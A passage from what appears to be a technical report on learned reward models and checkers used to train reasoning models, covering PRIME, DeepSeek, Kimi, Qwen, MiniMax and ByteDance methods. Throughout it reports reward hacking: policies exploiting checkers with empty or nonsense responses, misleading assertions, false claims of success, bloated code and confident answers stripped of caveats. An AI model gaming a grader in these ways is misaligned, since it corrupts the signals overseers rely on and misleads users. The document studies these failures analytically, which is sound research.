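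During reinforcement learning, a rule grades the policy's latest responses, and PRIME uses the grades to update both the policy and the reward model $\pi_\phi$. The reward model therefore keeps learning from the kind of text the policy currently writes. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that the policy's advantage combines the token rewards with the rule's grades.

Cui and colleagues report that PRIME raised the average benchmark score by 15.1% over its starting point, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on example solutions. That gain includes the effect of the rule, so it doesn't show how much the token rewards contributed. In a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, PRIME's model averaged 48.9% and their own rule-only model averaged 48.3%, but the two had different starting points and training data. The model card, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, lists 150,000 questions with four responses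 each, or 600,000 responses in total, about a ninth as many as in R1-Zero's run.

The token rewards may also be a poor guide to which steps are sound. Zhang and colleagues tested two reward models built with the same technique, and both scored about 31 at finding the first error, well below the 56.5 of the model trained on human labels. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) suggests that this happens because the model learns to fit a total for whole responses, but training then uses its values for unfinished ones. PRIME also needs reference answers to keep updating the reward model, so it doesn't extend learned rewards to tasks that a rule can't grade.

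### DeepSeek's proof verifier

Proofs are one such task, and DeepSeek had left them out of R1's training. Many proofs have no final answer for a rule to check. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs mechanically, but only if they are written in a formal language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted to train on proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so they used a learned reward.

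The reward comes from a language model called the verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier is a generative reward model with a rubric. It is not a process reward model in the strict sense because it gives one score to the whole proof, although its instructions require it to examine the key steps one by one.

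To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 contest problems that called for proofs, generated proofs for them, and had mathematicians score a sample. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's. If the verifier gives 1 to a proof that the expert gave 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

When the expert's score was 0, this reward gave the verifier full marks for scoring the proof 0, even if it had invented the faults it described. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. It rates whether the faults exist and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that rating. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier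 also produced those quality figures, so part of the increase may come from criticisms that it rates more highly but that are no better.

The model that writes the proofs, the generator, also has to assess its own work. If both parts have the right format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. If $m$ is 1, the rewards are:

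| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest for fixing it. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier gives a fatally flawed proof full marks, a generator that also rates the proof as perfect can get a reward of 1, while one that rates it 0 gets 0.76. The scheme works only as long as the verifier can find the faults in the generator's proofs.

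To keep the verifier ahead of the generator, the team retrained it on the generator's new proofs. R1's report had cited this kind of retraining as a drawback of learned rewards. Much of the labelling was automatic. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault. A proof got the lowest score reported if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments.

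Repeated analysis catches faults that the verifier detects only occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a fault, eight independent analyses catch it 57% of the time and 64 catch it 99.9% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with faults that the verifier never detects, and training would push a policy towards those faults.

The contest results suggest that such blind spots were not a serious problem. For each problem, the finished generator started with 64 proofs, had each analysed 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof. The generator solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The fully solved problems were those where a proof had passed all 64 analyses. Selecting so heavily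 for the verifier's approval would have favoured any false proof that the verifier scored highly, and the mathematicians' marks provide a gold score that the verifier didn't influence.

Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own, but the grades came from the verifier they had trained the generator to satisfy. The expert marks are much better evidence that a learned grader can train a strong prover, but they cover only the finished model. The paper doesn't give the number of training steps or track expert marks during training, so it is unclear how long the generator could train against one version of the verifier before the verifier needed replacing.

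## Models that check an answer against a reference

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier had to assess proofs without a correct answer to compare them with. Many other questions have a known answer, but it can take too many forms for a program to match reliably, so developers often have a language model compare the response with the reference answer. DeepSeek considered this kind of learned reward robust against hacking, but policies in several later experiments learned to exploit it.

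### Why developers needed a checker

*Kimi k1.5* gives the example of a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2), which are the same answer in different forms. Algebra software can confirm that. It works less well when the match depends on the question, as with 45 and π/4, which agree only if the question asks for an angle. It can't be used to check short answers in words, such as "it gets cheaper" when the reference answer is "the price falls", which means the same thing but shares no words with it.

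Matching programs miss more correct answers outside maths. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a revised version of their study of these programs, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on questions from fields such as physics and finance. The programs recognised only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers, compared with an average of 86% on maths datasets.

A model-based answer checker receives the reference answer along with the question and the response, so its task is narrower than judging quality. On the dice question, it only has to recognise that "ten in thirty-six" equals 5/18, not find a miscount.

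The reference answer should also make the checker harder to mislead as the policy improves, because the checker can compare a persuasive wrong answer with the right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a model that judged responses without a reference. It rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one.

### Checkers that reason before the verdict

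The Kimi team trained two checkers for maths, each on about 800,000 examples. One output a single number for whether the response was correct, and the other wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second about 98.5%. The team used the second in reinforcement learning. Only the second checker's training examples included written reasoning, so its higher accuracy may not come entirely from reasoning before each verdict.

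ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes a similar pair in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), its report on a reasoning model. Seed-Verifier is a language model that follows principles written by people and answers yes or no. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons before it gives a verdict. ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning, treating verification as another task with a correct answer.

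| Checker | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | Over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Over 99% | 99.3% |

The second column exaggerates the difference, because ByteDance drew its cases from those that Seed-Verifier judged inconsistently. For example, Seed-Verifier might accept 524288 as equal to 2¹⁹ on one attempt and reject it on the next. Still, the reasoning version made about 3 errors, compared with about 79 for Seed-Verifier. ByteDance accepted using much more GPU time to get this accuracy. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) also found that checkers of various sizes judged scientific answers better when they reasoned first. Alibaba also used a reference-based judge as one of three types of reward for Qwen3.

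ByteDance also made the checker's task easier by changing the questions. It turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which are harder to guess, and altered some maths problems so that their answers were whole numbers. When strong models agreed with each other but not with the reference answer, human experts checked the reference, since the checker can't correct for a wrong one.

ByteDance cited reward hacking as one reason for building Seed-Thinking-Verifier, arguing that the verifier's detailed reasoning makes loopholes harder to exploit. The accuracy figures don't test this claim, because they were measured on responses from models that had not learned to fool the verifier.

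### DeepSeek's statement

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two kinds of reward as resistant to hacking: rules, and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one. It says the second kind works best when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and doesn't extend well to long or open-ended writing.

This qualifies DeepSeek's broader objection to neural reward models, since an answer checker is also a neural network. The two positions are consistent if the objection applies only to models that judge without a reference, but DeepSeek didn't state that distinction. It also gave no measurements to support the claim, such as gold scores tracked over a long training run against a checker.

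### A more accurate checker that failed in training

Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that could test DeepSeek's claim. They extended their comparison of rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy, in which a small language model rechecks the answers that a matching program rejects. They trained the policy with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o mark new responses to 1,000 training questions to get a gold score.

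The first checker was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with no special training for the task. The researchers then trained a copy of it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the program had rejected, this training raised average precision across four datasets from 68% to 73%, and average recall from 49% to 62%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. The table shows the accuracy of each full system on DeepScaleR and the policy's best average score on six maths benchmarks.

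| Reward | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average score | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0% | None seen |
| Program and untrained checker | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3% | None seen |
| Program and trained checker | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6% | After about 450 steps |

The two systems with a checker were almost equally accurate before training, but only the one with the trained checker failed. At around step 450, its reward suddenly rose while the marks GPT-4o gave fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character or a long stretch of nonsense. It had produced about 3.7 million responses by step 450, with 1,024 questions per step and 8 responses to each.

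The trained checker failed in the same way on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy trained with it averaged 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for one trained with the program alone. On the science questions, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's marks after about 200 steps. The policy then scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its 36.4% before training. Training with the program alone raised the score to 41.4%, even though the program failed to recognize more than half of the correct answers.

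Training against a checker doesn't always end this way. Another trained checker, general-verifier, was more accurate than the researchers' own checker and raised the average score on Skywork-OR1 to 60.6%.

The runs used no KL penalty, but one as small as R1-Zero's would have made little difference. With β at 0.001, the penalty on the billion-to-one gibberish in the earlier example is about 0.02, while a false positive adds a full point to the reward.

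Huang and colleagues then tested various checkers with 13 kinds of deceptive or meaningless answers to 471 problems. Training had made their checker more vulnerable to most of the kinds they highlight. For instance, it accepted 35.0% of answers that opened with a misleading assertion, up from 21.7% before training. But its acceptance of nonsense text fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, although nonsense was one of the exploits the policy had found. The untrained checker also accepted more than 20% of several kinds of bad answer, yet no policy exploited it. The researchers suspect their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses. Such tests can reveal a flaw without showing whether a given policy will find it.

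The safest checker was xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to give a verdict without written reasoning. It accepted at most about 1% of the highlighted kinds of bad answer. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to sway the verdict, the opposite of what ByteDance argues. xVerify also had different training data from the checker that failed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

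### Accepting responses that contain no answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The checker was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model about ten times the size of Huang's policy. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs had become the same short phrase, an introduction to reasoning with no reasoning after it.

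Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such empty responses on 12 checkers, using questions from five datasets. Some responses were only a space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock openings to a solution. The table shows how often several checkers accepted them, alongside the same checkers' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary responses labelled by people.

| Checker | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
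|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B checker | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and the retrained checker have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of empty responses and the retrained checker accepts almost none. Among the reasonably accurate Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty responses than those with 32 and 72 billion, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

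Huang and colleagues got a very different result for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted at most 1.3% of each kind of bad answer they highlight. The instructions probably explain much of the gap, because Huang and colleagues told checkers without special training to reject nonsense and didn't show them the question. When Zhao and colleagues also left the question out, the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted bad answers fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition maths. On more general questions, where a checker is most likely to need the question for context, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Leaving the question out therefore works best on maths, where a program could already check many of the answers.

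Asking checkers to reason didn't reliably stop them from accepting empty responses. Zhao and colleagues had each checker reason step by step five times and took a majority vote. The share of empty responses accepted fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. These were general-purpose models told to reason, whereas Kimi and ByteDance trained their checkers to do it, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from such training.

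Zhao and colleagues trained the retrained checker from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 labelled responses and 20,000 added examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled as wrong. They made sure that none of the added examples matched the empty responses in the test. An earlier checker, trained from the same model on the 160,000 responses alone, accepted 1.1% of the empty responses on average and 11.5% in the worst case. Ordinary training therefore accounts for most of the improvement here, while in Huang's experiment it made a checker easier to fool. This may be because these two checkers learned to give a verdict directly and Huang's learned to write reasoning first.

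The extra examples closely resemble the attacks they prevent. Zhao and colleagues note that misleading cues could also appear at the end of a response, for instance as a claim to have verified the answer. They leave those cases to future work.

Longer tasks give the policy other ways to exploit a checker. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a simulated environment, compares an agent's actions with a reference list and uses a language model to judge the parts that needn't match exactly. When the developers used this comparison as a reward, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complicated code until the language model accepted them. The developers stopped this exploit by adding a general style check.

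### How GRPO amplifies a rare error

A checker that is right 99% of the time may seem accurate enough, but GRPO gives a lot of weight to its mistakes on hard questions. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses and all are wrong. If the checker rejects them all, the policy learns nothing. If it accepts one by mistake, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), about 0.242. The advantages are

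$$\frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx +3.87 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx -0.26$$

The accepted response gets the same large advantage as a single correct response would, and the policy learns only from the mistake.

If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of wrong responses, independently of each other, about 15% of groups of 16 wrong responses contain at least one false positive. Suppose that in a run the size of R1-Zero's, 8 of the 32 questions in each step are too hard for the policy to answer correctly. Over 10,400 steps, about 12,000 groups would reward only wrong responses. ByteDance discards groups in which every response gets the same score, but a group with one false positive would stay in the batch.

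These updates do limited harm if the false positives have nothing in common, since each one pushes the policy in a different direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors using the share of correct responses a checker accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts. Learning slows as this difference shrinks, but it still goes in the right direction while the difference is positive. If Kimi's scalar checker had been right 84.4% of the time on both correct and wrong responses, the difference would be 0.844 − 0.156, or about 0.69. By this theory, even this weaker checker would have been usable if its errors were random.

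In experiments, models also tolerated random errors in the rewards, within limits. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong.

Accepting an empty response is a different kind of error because the policy can give the same response to every question. In experiments on a small model, Li and colleagues found more hacking when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on more problems, even though its overall false positive rate stayed the same. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the most successful empty response on 88.6% of competition maths problems, so a policy that solves 60% of them would get more reward by always giving that response.

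Once nearly all responses use the exploit, GRPO cannot correct it. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are empty and the verifier accepts them. If the remaining response is a real attempt, it gets an advantage of −3.87 when it fails, and when it succeeds it gets the same reward as the empty responses, so all 16 advantages are zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effects of such errors by adding them to an otherwise accurate checker for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing one particular trigger word. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

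Chance also affects whether a training run succeeds. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy was trained ten times against the same kind of yes-or-no judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A single successful run, such as the one with xVerify, is therefore limited evidence that a checker is safe.

### What a static accuracy figure measures

Static accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on a fixed set of responses. It gives a good idea of how many correct answers will go unrewarded early in training and how much random errors will slow learning. It can also justify the choice of a checker for marking benchmarks or selecting training data, where no policy adapts to the verdicts.

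A checker's accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of how it handles responses that are rare in that set. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a feature that makes the checker accept it whatever the answer. A test set of 2,000 responses has an 82% chance of containing no such response, and the flaw would lower expected accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. But a single training step in Huang's experiment, with 8,192 responses, would have a 56% chance of containing at least one, and ten steps would almost certainly contain several. The policy would then start to produce more of them, and the checker's accuracy on the policy's responses would fall while its accuracy on the test set stayed the same.

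## Generative reward models for open-ended tasks

An answer checker needs a reference answer, and many requests don't have one. A question about whether to repair an old washing machine, or a request for a report on a new type of battery, could have several good responses with little in common, and no program can reliably tell them from bad ones. DeepSeek trained R1 on such requests with scalar reward models, but only for 400 steps. In later reports, DeepSeek and Moonshot describe using generative reward models instead.

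Developers adopted generative reward models partly to reduce the cost of human labels. A scalar reward model learns what people want from many human judgements, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives this as a drawback. A generative model can take its criteria from a prompt, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the prompt. They can also check its written reasons for mistakes, although those reasons may not be what determined the score.

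### From a rubric to a reward

The process starts with a rubric. *RankBuffer* (2026), a paper on rewards for open-ended writing, describes a typical method. Before training, a language model reads each request and seven existing responses, ranked from best to worst, then writes three to five criteria and weights each from 1 to 5. The rubric stays fixed throughout training.

For the washing machine request, a rubric might reward a response for recommending repair or replacement (weight 5), comparing the costs (4), considering the machine's age (3) and staying under 200 words (1). During training, the judge receives the request, the rubric and a response, and assesses the response in writing against each criterion. A program then extracts the verdicts and computes a weighted score, as in the bear story example. This score replaces the 0 or 1 that a rule would give.

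Alternatively, the judge can compare responses in pairs and say which is better. The comparisons produce a ranking, and a response's reward can be, for example, the share of comparisons it wins. Small differences may be easier to judge side by side, but the number of pairs grows quickly with group size. A group of 16 responses needs 16 scores or 120 comparisons. Over a run the size of R1-Zero's, that comes to about 5.3 million scores or 40 million comparisons.

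Developers can also use one rubric for every request. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) cites earlier work with both fixed rubrics and rubrics written for each request. A fixed rubric only has to be written once and can cover general qualities such as clarity, but it won't include request-specific criteria such as a comparison of repair costs. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and write long reports with citations, uses a separate weighted rubric for each question. The paper argues that concrete criteria reduce the influence of the judge's own biases.

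That argument is reasonable for a criterion such as "compares the costs", but less so for "explains the decision clearly". A rubric written before training also may not penalise a bad habit that the policy picks up after a thousand steps. Adding more detail can't easily fix this, because the rubric's author has seen only ordinary responses.

### DeepSeek-GRM and self-written principles

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), released three months after R1, presented a generative reward model called DeepSeek-GRM. It reads a request and one or more responses, writes principles suited to them, criticises each response and scores it from 1 to 10. The main version has 27 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 2.

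The researchers first tested whether principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Gemma chose the better response 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with principles selected from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles (75.9%, against 76.1% without them) and a little from the selected ones (77.8%). The selection kept only principles that had led to the known correct verdict. This can't be done for a new request, where the correct verdict is unknown, so the 68.0% and 77.8% figures show what good principles could achieve, not the accuracy to expect in use.

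Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write better principles. They first fine-tuned it on judgements that agreed with existing preference labels, then trained it using GRPO with a rule-based reward. The judge received +1 if it gave the best response the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The preference labels served as reference answers, so the judge's scores could be checked by rule even though the responses themselves could not.

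This training needed a strong KL penalty. The researchers tried coefficients from 0 to 0.08 and found training most stable at 0.08, which is 80 times the coefficient used for R1-Zero. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks and became biased in certain domains.

A generative judge can also assess the same responses several times, writing different principles each time. DeepSeek-GRM does this and adds up the scores. If it gives two responses 7 and 7, then 8 and 6, then 6 and 7, the totals are 21 and 20. Repetition can therefore separate responses that a single judgement would rate equally. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had already described voting with V3 as the judge. Liu and colleagues added a "meta" reward model, a scalar network that predicts whether each judgement is correct, and counted only the half of the judgements it rated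 highest.

The judge was compared with a scalar reward model trained from the same base model on compatible data. Most of the figures are percentages of cases in which the model picked the best response.

| Test | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 32 judgements | 32 judgements, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety and reasoning) | 81.7 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference (choices by the public) | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
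| PPE Correctness (tasks with checkable answers) | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

With one judgement, the generative model is only 1.3 points better on average and does worse on two of the four tests. Its lead comes mainly from RMB, where it scores 11.1 points higher. Filtering helps more than extra votes, since eight filtered judgements average 72.0, compared with 71.0 for 32 unfiltered ones. But the filter is itself a scalar reward model, so a policy trained on these scores could exploit the filter's errors too.

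DeepSeek-GRM's results were weakest on tasks with checkable answers. On pairs of Python programs, it chose the correct one 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers supplied reference answers, its accuracy on checkable tasks rose from 59.8% to 91.6% overall, and from 68.8% to 97.5% on maths. These figures support the division that DeepSeek had made for R1, since without a reference answer this judge was a poor substitute for a test suite.

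Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM, so their results measure accuracy on fixed responses, not resistance to hacking. They left its use in reinforcement learning to future work and cited its slowness as an obstacle. As a partial solution, they suggested writing the principles in advance and storing them, much as *RankBuffer* later did with its rubrics.

Their training times also roughly indicate how much compute it takes to retrain a learned judge, which the R1 reports did not specify. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 34.8 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 4,500 GPU hours. That is about 4% of the GPU time for R1-Zero's run, although on an older type of GPU and for a much smaller model than R1. One round of training is feasible at this size, but 26 rounds would take more GPU hours than R1-Zero itself.

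### Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1

Alibaba's report on Qwen3, published in May 2025, divides rewards for general training into three types. Rules cover tasks such as following format instructions. When a task has a reference answer but a program can't check the response against it, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct does the scoring. For everything else, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences scores the response without a reference answer. Alibaba described well-designed rules as a way to prevent reward hacking, but the second type of reward relied on the same model that accepted two-thirds of empty responses in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Alibaba's instructions to the model may have made it harder to fool.

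The Chinese company MiniMax used a generative reward model for general tasks in MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model it released in June 2025. The reward model tended to prefer longer responses, whether or not their reasoning was better. MiniMax tried to remove this bias beforehand, for example by varying the lengths of responses in the reward model's training data, but reported that such measures often failed once reinforcement learning began. It therefore monitored response length during training and recalibrated the reward model when responses grew longer without better results on the tasks. This account of a learned reward being exploited is more direct than the one in the main text of the R1 report, though MiniMax published no measurements of the problem.

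### Kimi K2 as its own judge

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (July 2025) describes a general model that judges its own responses to open-ended requests. The model writes several responses, then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs and ranking them. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained it to judge by fine-tuning it on a mixture of public and internal preference data.

The critic uses three sets of rubrics. Three core rubrics cover the assistant's general behaviour: clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two prescriptive rubrics are intended to eliminate reward hacking. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and the other forbids explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request. Some rubrics can be mandatory, and the critic sets the weight of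 the others.

The prescriptive rubrics suggest which exploits Moonshot was worried about. A sentence such as "This answer covers all your needs" adds nothing for the user, but it can sway a judge checking whether the response covers those needs. Moonshot took a similar precaution when training K2 to follow complex instructions. Programs checked requirements such as length, a language model judged the less precise ones, and a "hack-check" looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed the instructions.

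To keep the critic up to date, Moonshot continued training it during reinforcement learning on the policy's latest responses to questions with checkable answers. If the critic prefers a wrong maths solution to a right one, the known answer exposes the mistake. Moonshot expected the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. Training the critic this way addresses one of the objections in the R1 paper, because rules supply the labels, so nobody has to compare new responses by hand.

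It is uncertain how far a critic's training on maths carries over to open-ended tasks. Practice at finding errors in maths may help it notice a contradiction in a piece of advice, but does little to teach it to prefer a lively story to a dull one. The critic also shares the policy's strengths and weaknesses because they are the same model. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain repair is cheap, it can make that error in its response and then miss it as critic.

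In an appendix, Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour responses that "appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective questions, and that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. The rules discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and the core rubrics reward a single clear recommendation. Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace a washing machine but doesn't give the repair quote. The rubrics favour a response that recommends replacing it over one that says the answer depends on the quote, even though the second may be more honest.

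So rules meant to stop one kind of empty wording may also have suppressed useful warnings. The policy can raise its reward just by leaving out caveats, without finding an unusual string or a bug. A KL penalty would do little to stop such a small change. More votes from the same critic wouldn't help either, because the criteria themselves favor answers without caveats.

Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing and other areas, but supports this only with results for the finished model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 59.3% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. A language model judged those comparisons, and it may have the same preferences as the critic. K2 also ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena website, based on more than 3,000 user votes. These results make a severe failure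 on everyday requests unlikely, but they don't show how much the self-critique reward contributed or whether the reward became a worse measure of true quality during training.

K2's training also used a narrower learned reward, from a separate judge that checked each sentence of a response for factual claims that the text given to the model didn't support. This is easier than judging overall quality because the judge can compare each sentence with that text, much as an answer checker compares a response with a reference answer.

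### DeepSeek-V3.2 and the expansion of checkable tasks

By December 2025, DeepSeek had made a generative reward model part of its main training process. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reasoning and agent tasks used a rule-based reward for the result, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. A generative reward model scored general tasks, using a separate rubric for each prompt. Search tasks used both kinds of reward. Some had verified answers, while others came from DeepSeek's helpfulness data and were scored by a generative reward model using detailed rubrics.

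DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent and general tasks in a single stage that lasted thousands of steps, rather than saving the learned reward for the end as it had with R1. It said this balances performance across tasks and avoids the forgetting that can occur when a model trains on them in separate stages. DeepSeek didn't report the share of general prompts, but the policy probably trained against a learned reward for much longer than R1 did.

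Mixing the tasks may prevent the fall in programming results that DeepSeek presented as evidence of reward hacking. If programming questions stay in the mix, any such fall also lowers the rule-based reward, so training works against it. But the policy could still exploit the judge on writing or advice, so steady programming scores would no longer indicate that the helpfulness reward was sound.

DeepSeek also changed GRPO in V3.2 so that it subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the earlier example with scores of 0.51 and 0.50, this shrinks the advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +0.0075 and −0.0025. A trivial difference in the judge's scores therefore has little effect, but a large scoring error still has a large one. DeepSeek didn't present this change as a defence against hacking. Moonshot's algorithm for K2 also omits the division.

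Some of DeepSeek's work made more tasks checkable by a program instead of improving the judge. An automated agent built 1,827 environments, each with its own data, tools and checking program, and these environments supplied 4,417 tasks. In one task, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and have ratings of at least 4.0. Finding such a plan is difficult, but a program can easily check one.

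Travel advice is normally an open-ended task. DeepSeek made it checkable by specifying every criterion and leaving out whether the trip would be enjoyable. The reward is therefore harder to exploit but covers less of what a real traveller wants. DeepSeek tested whether skills learned this way carry over by training a version of the model on these artificial tasks alone and comparing it with earlier versions on other agent tasks. It ran no comparable test of the general reward, such as training with and without the rubrics or tracking human ratings as the judge's scores rose.

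### Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4

In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and extended them to image tasks. For example, when the model has to locate an object, a program measures how much the model's box overlaps the correct one, so the model can earn partial credit without a learned judge. For some visual puzzles, Moonshot used K2 to check the answers.

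Moonshot again used generative reward models for general tasks, but also added them to rule-based rewards for tasks with checkable results. A coding agent's program may pass its tests but be badly explained, and a web page may work but look ugly. The generative reward models assess qualities such as helpfulness, the right amount of detail and the appearance of what an agent produces.

If a judge's score is added to the rule-based reward, a high score can make up for a failed test, as with scalar reward models, unless the judge's maximum score is smaller than the reward for passing. Moonshot says it applies the judges on top of verified signals but does not give the weights.

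To reduce hacking, Moonshot uses several rubrics for different kinds of task. If a policy learns to score well on one rubric by writing long bullet lists, for instance, another may penalise them. This protects against flaws in individual rubrics, but less against a flaw in the judge itself, such as a tendency to accept false claims of success, because the same judge may make that mistake under every rubric. Moonshot does not report measurements comparing hacking under one rubric with hacking under several.

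*DeepSeek-V4* goes further than V3.2 by abandoning scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and using the policy itself as the generative judge. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek states that the model's reasoning makes the scores highly robust, but it published no test of this. It also states that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. For tasks that are easy to verify, DeepSeek still recommends simple rules or test cases.

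V4 also changes where the learned reward enters the process. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards suited to its field. It then trains the final model to imitate them, minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The final model writes its own responses and learns to give each next token the probabilities that the relevant specialist would. This replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for V3.2.

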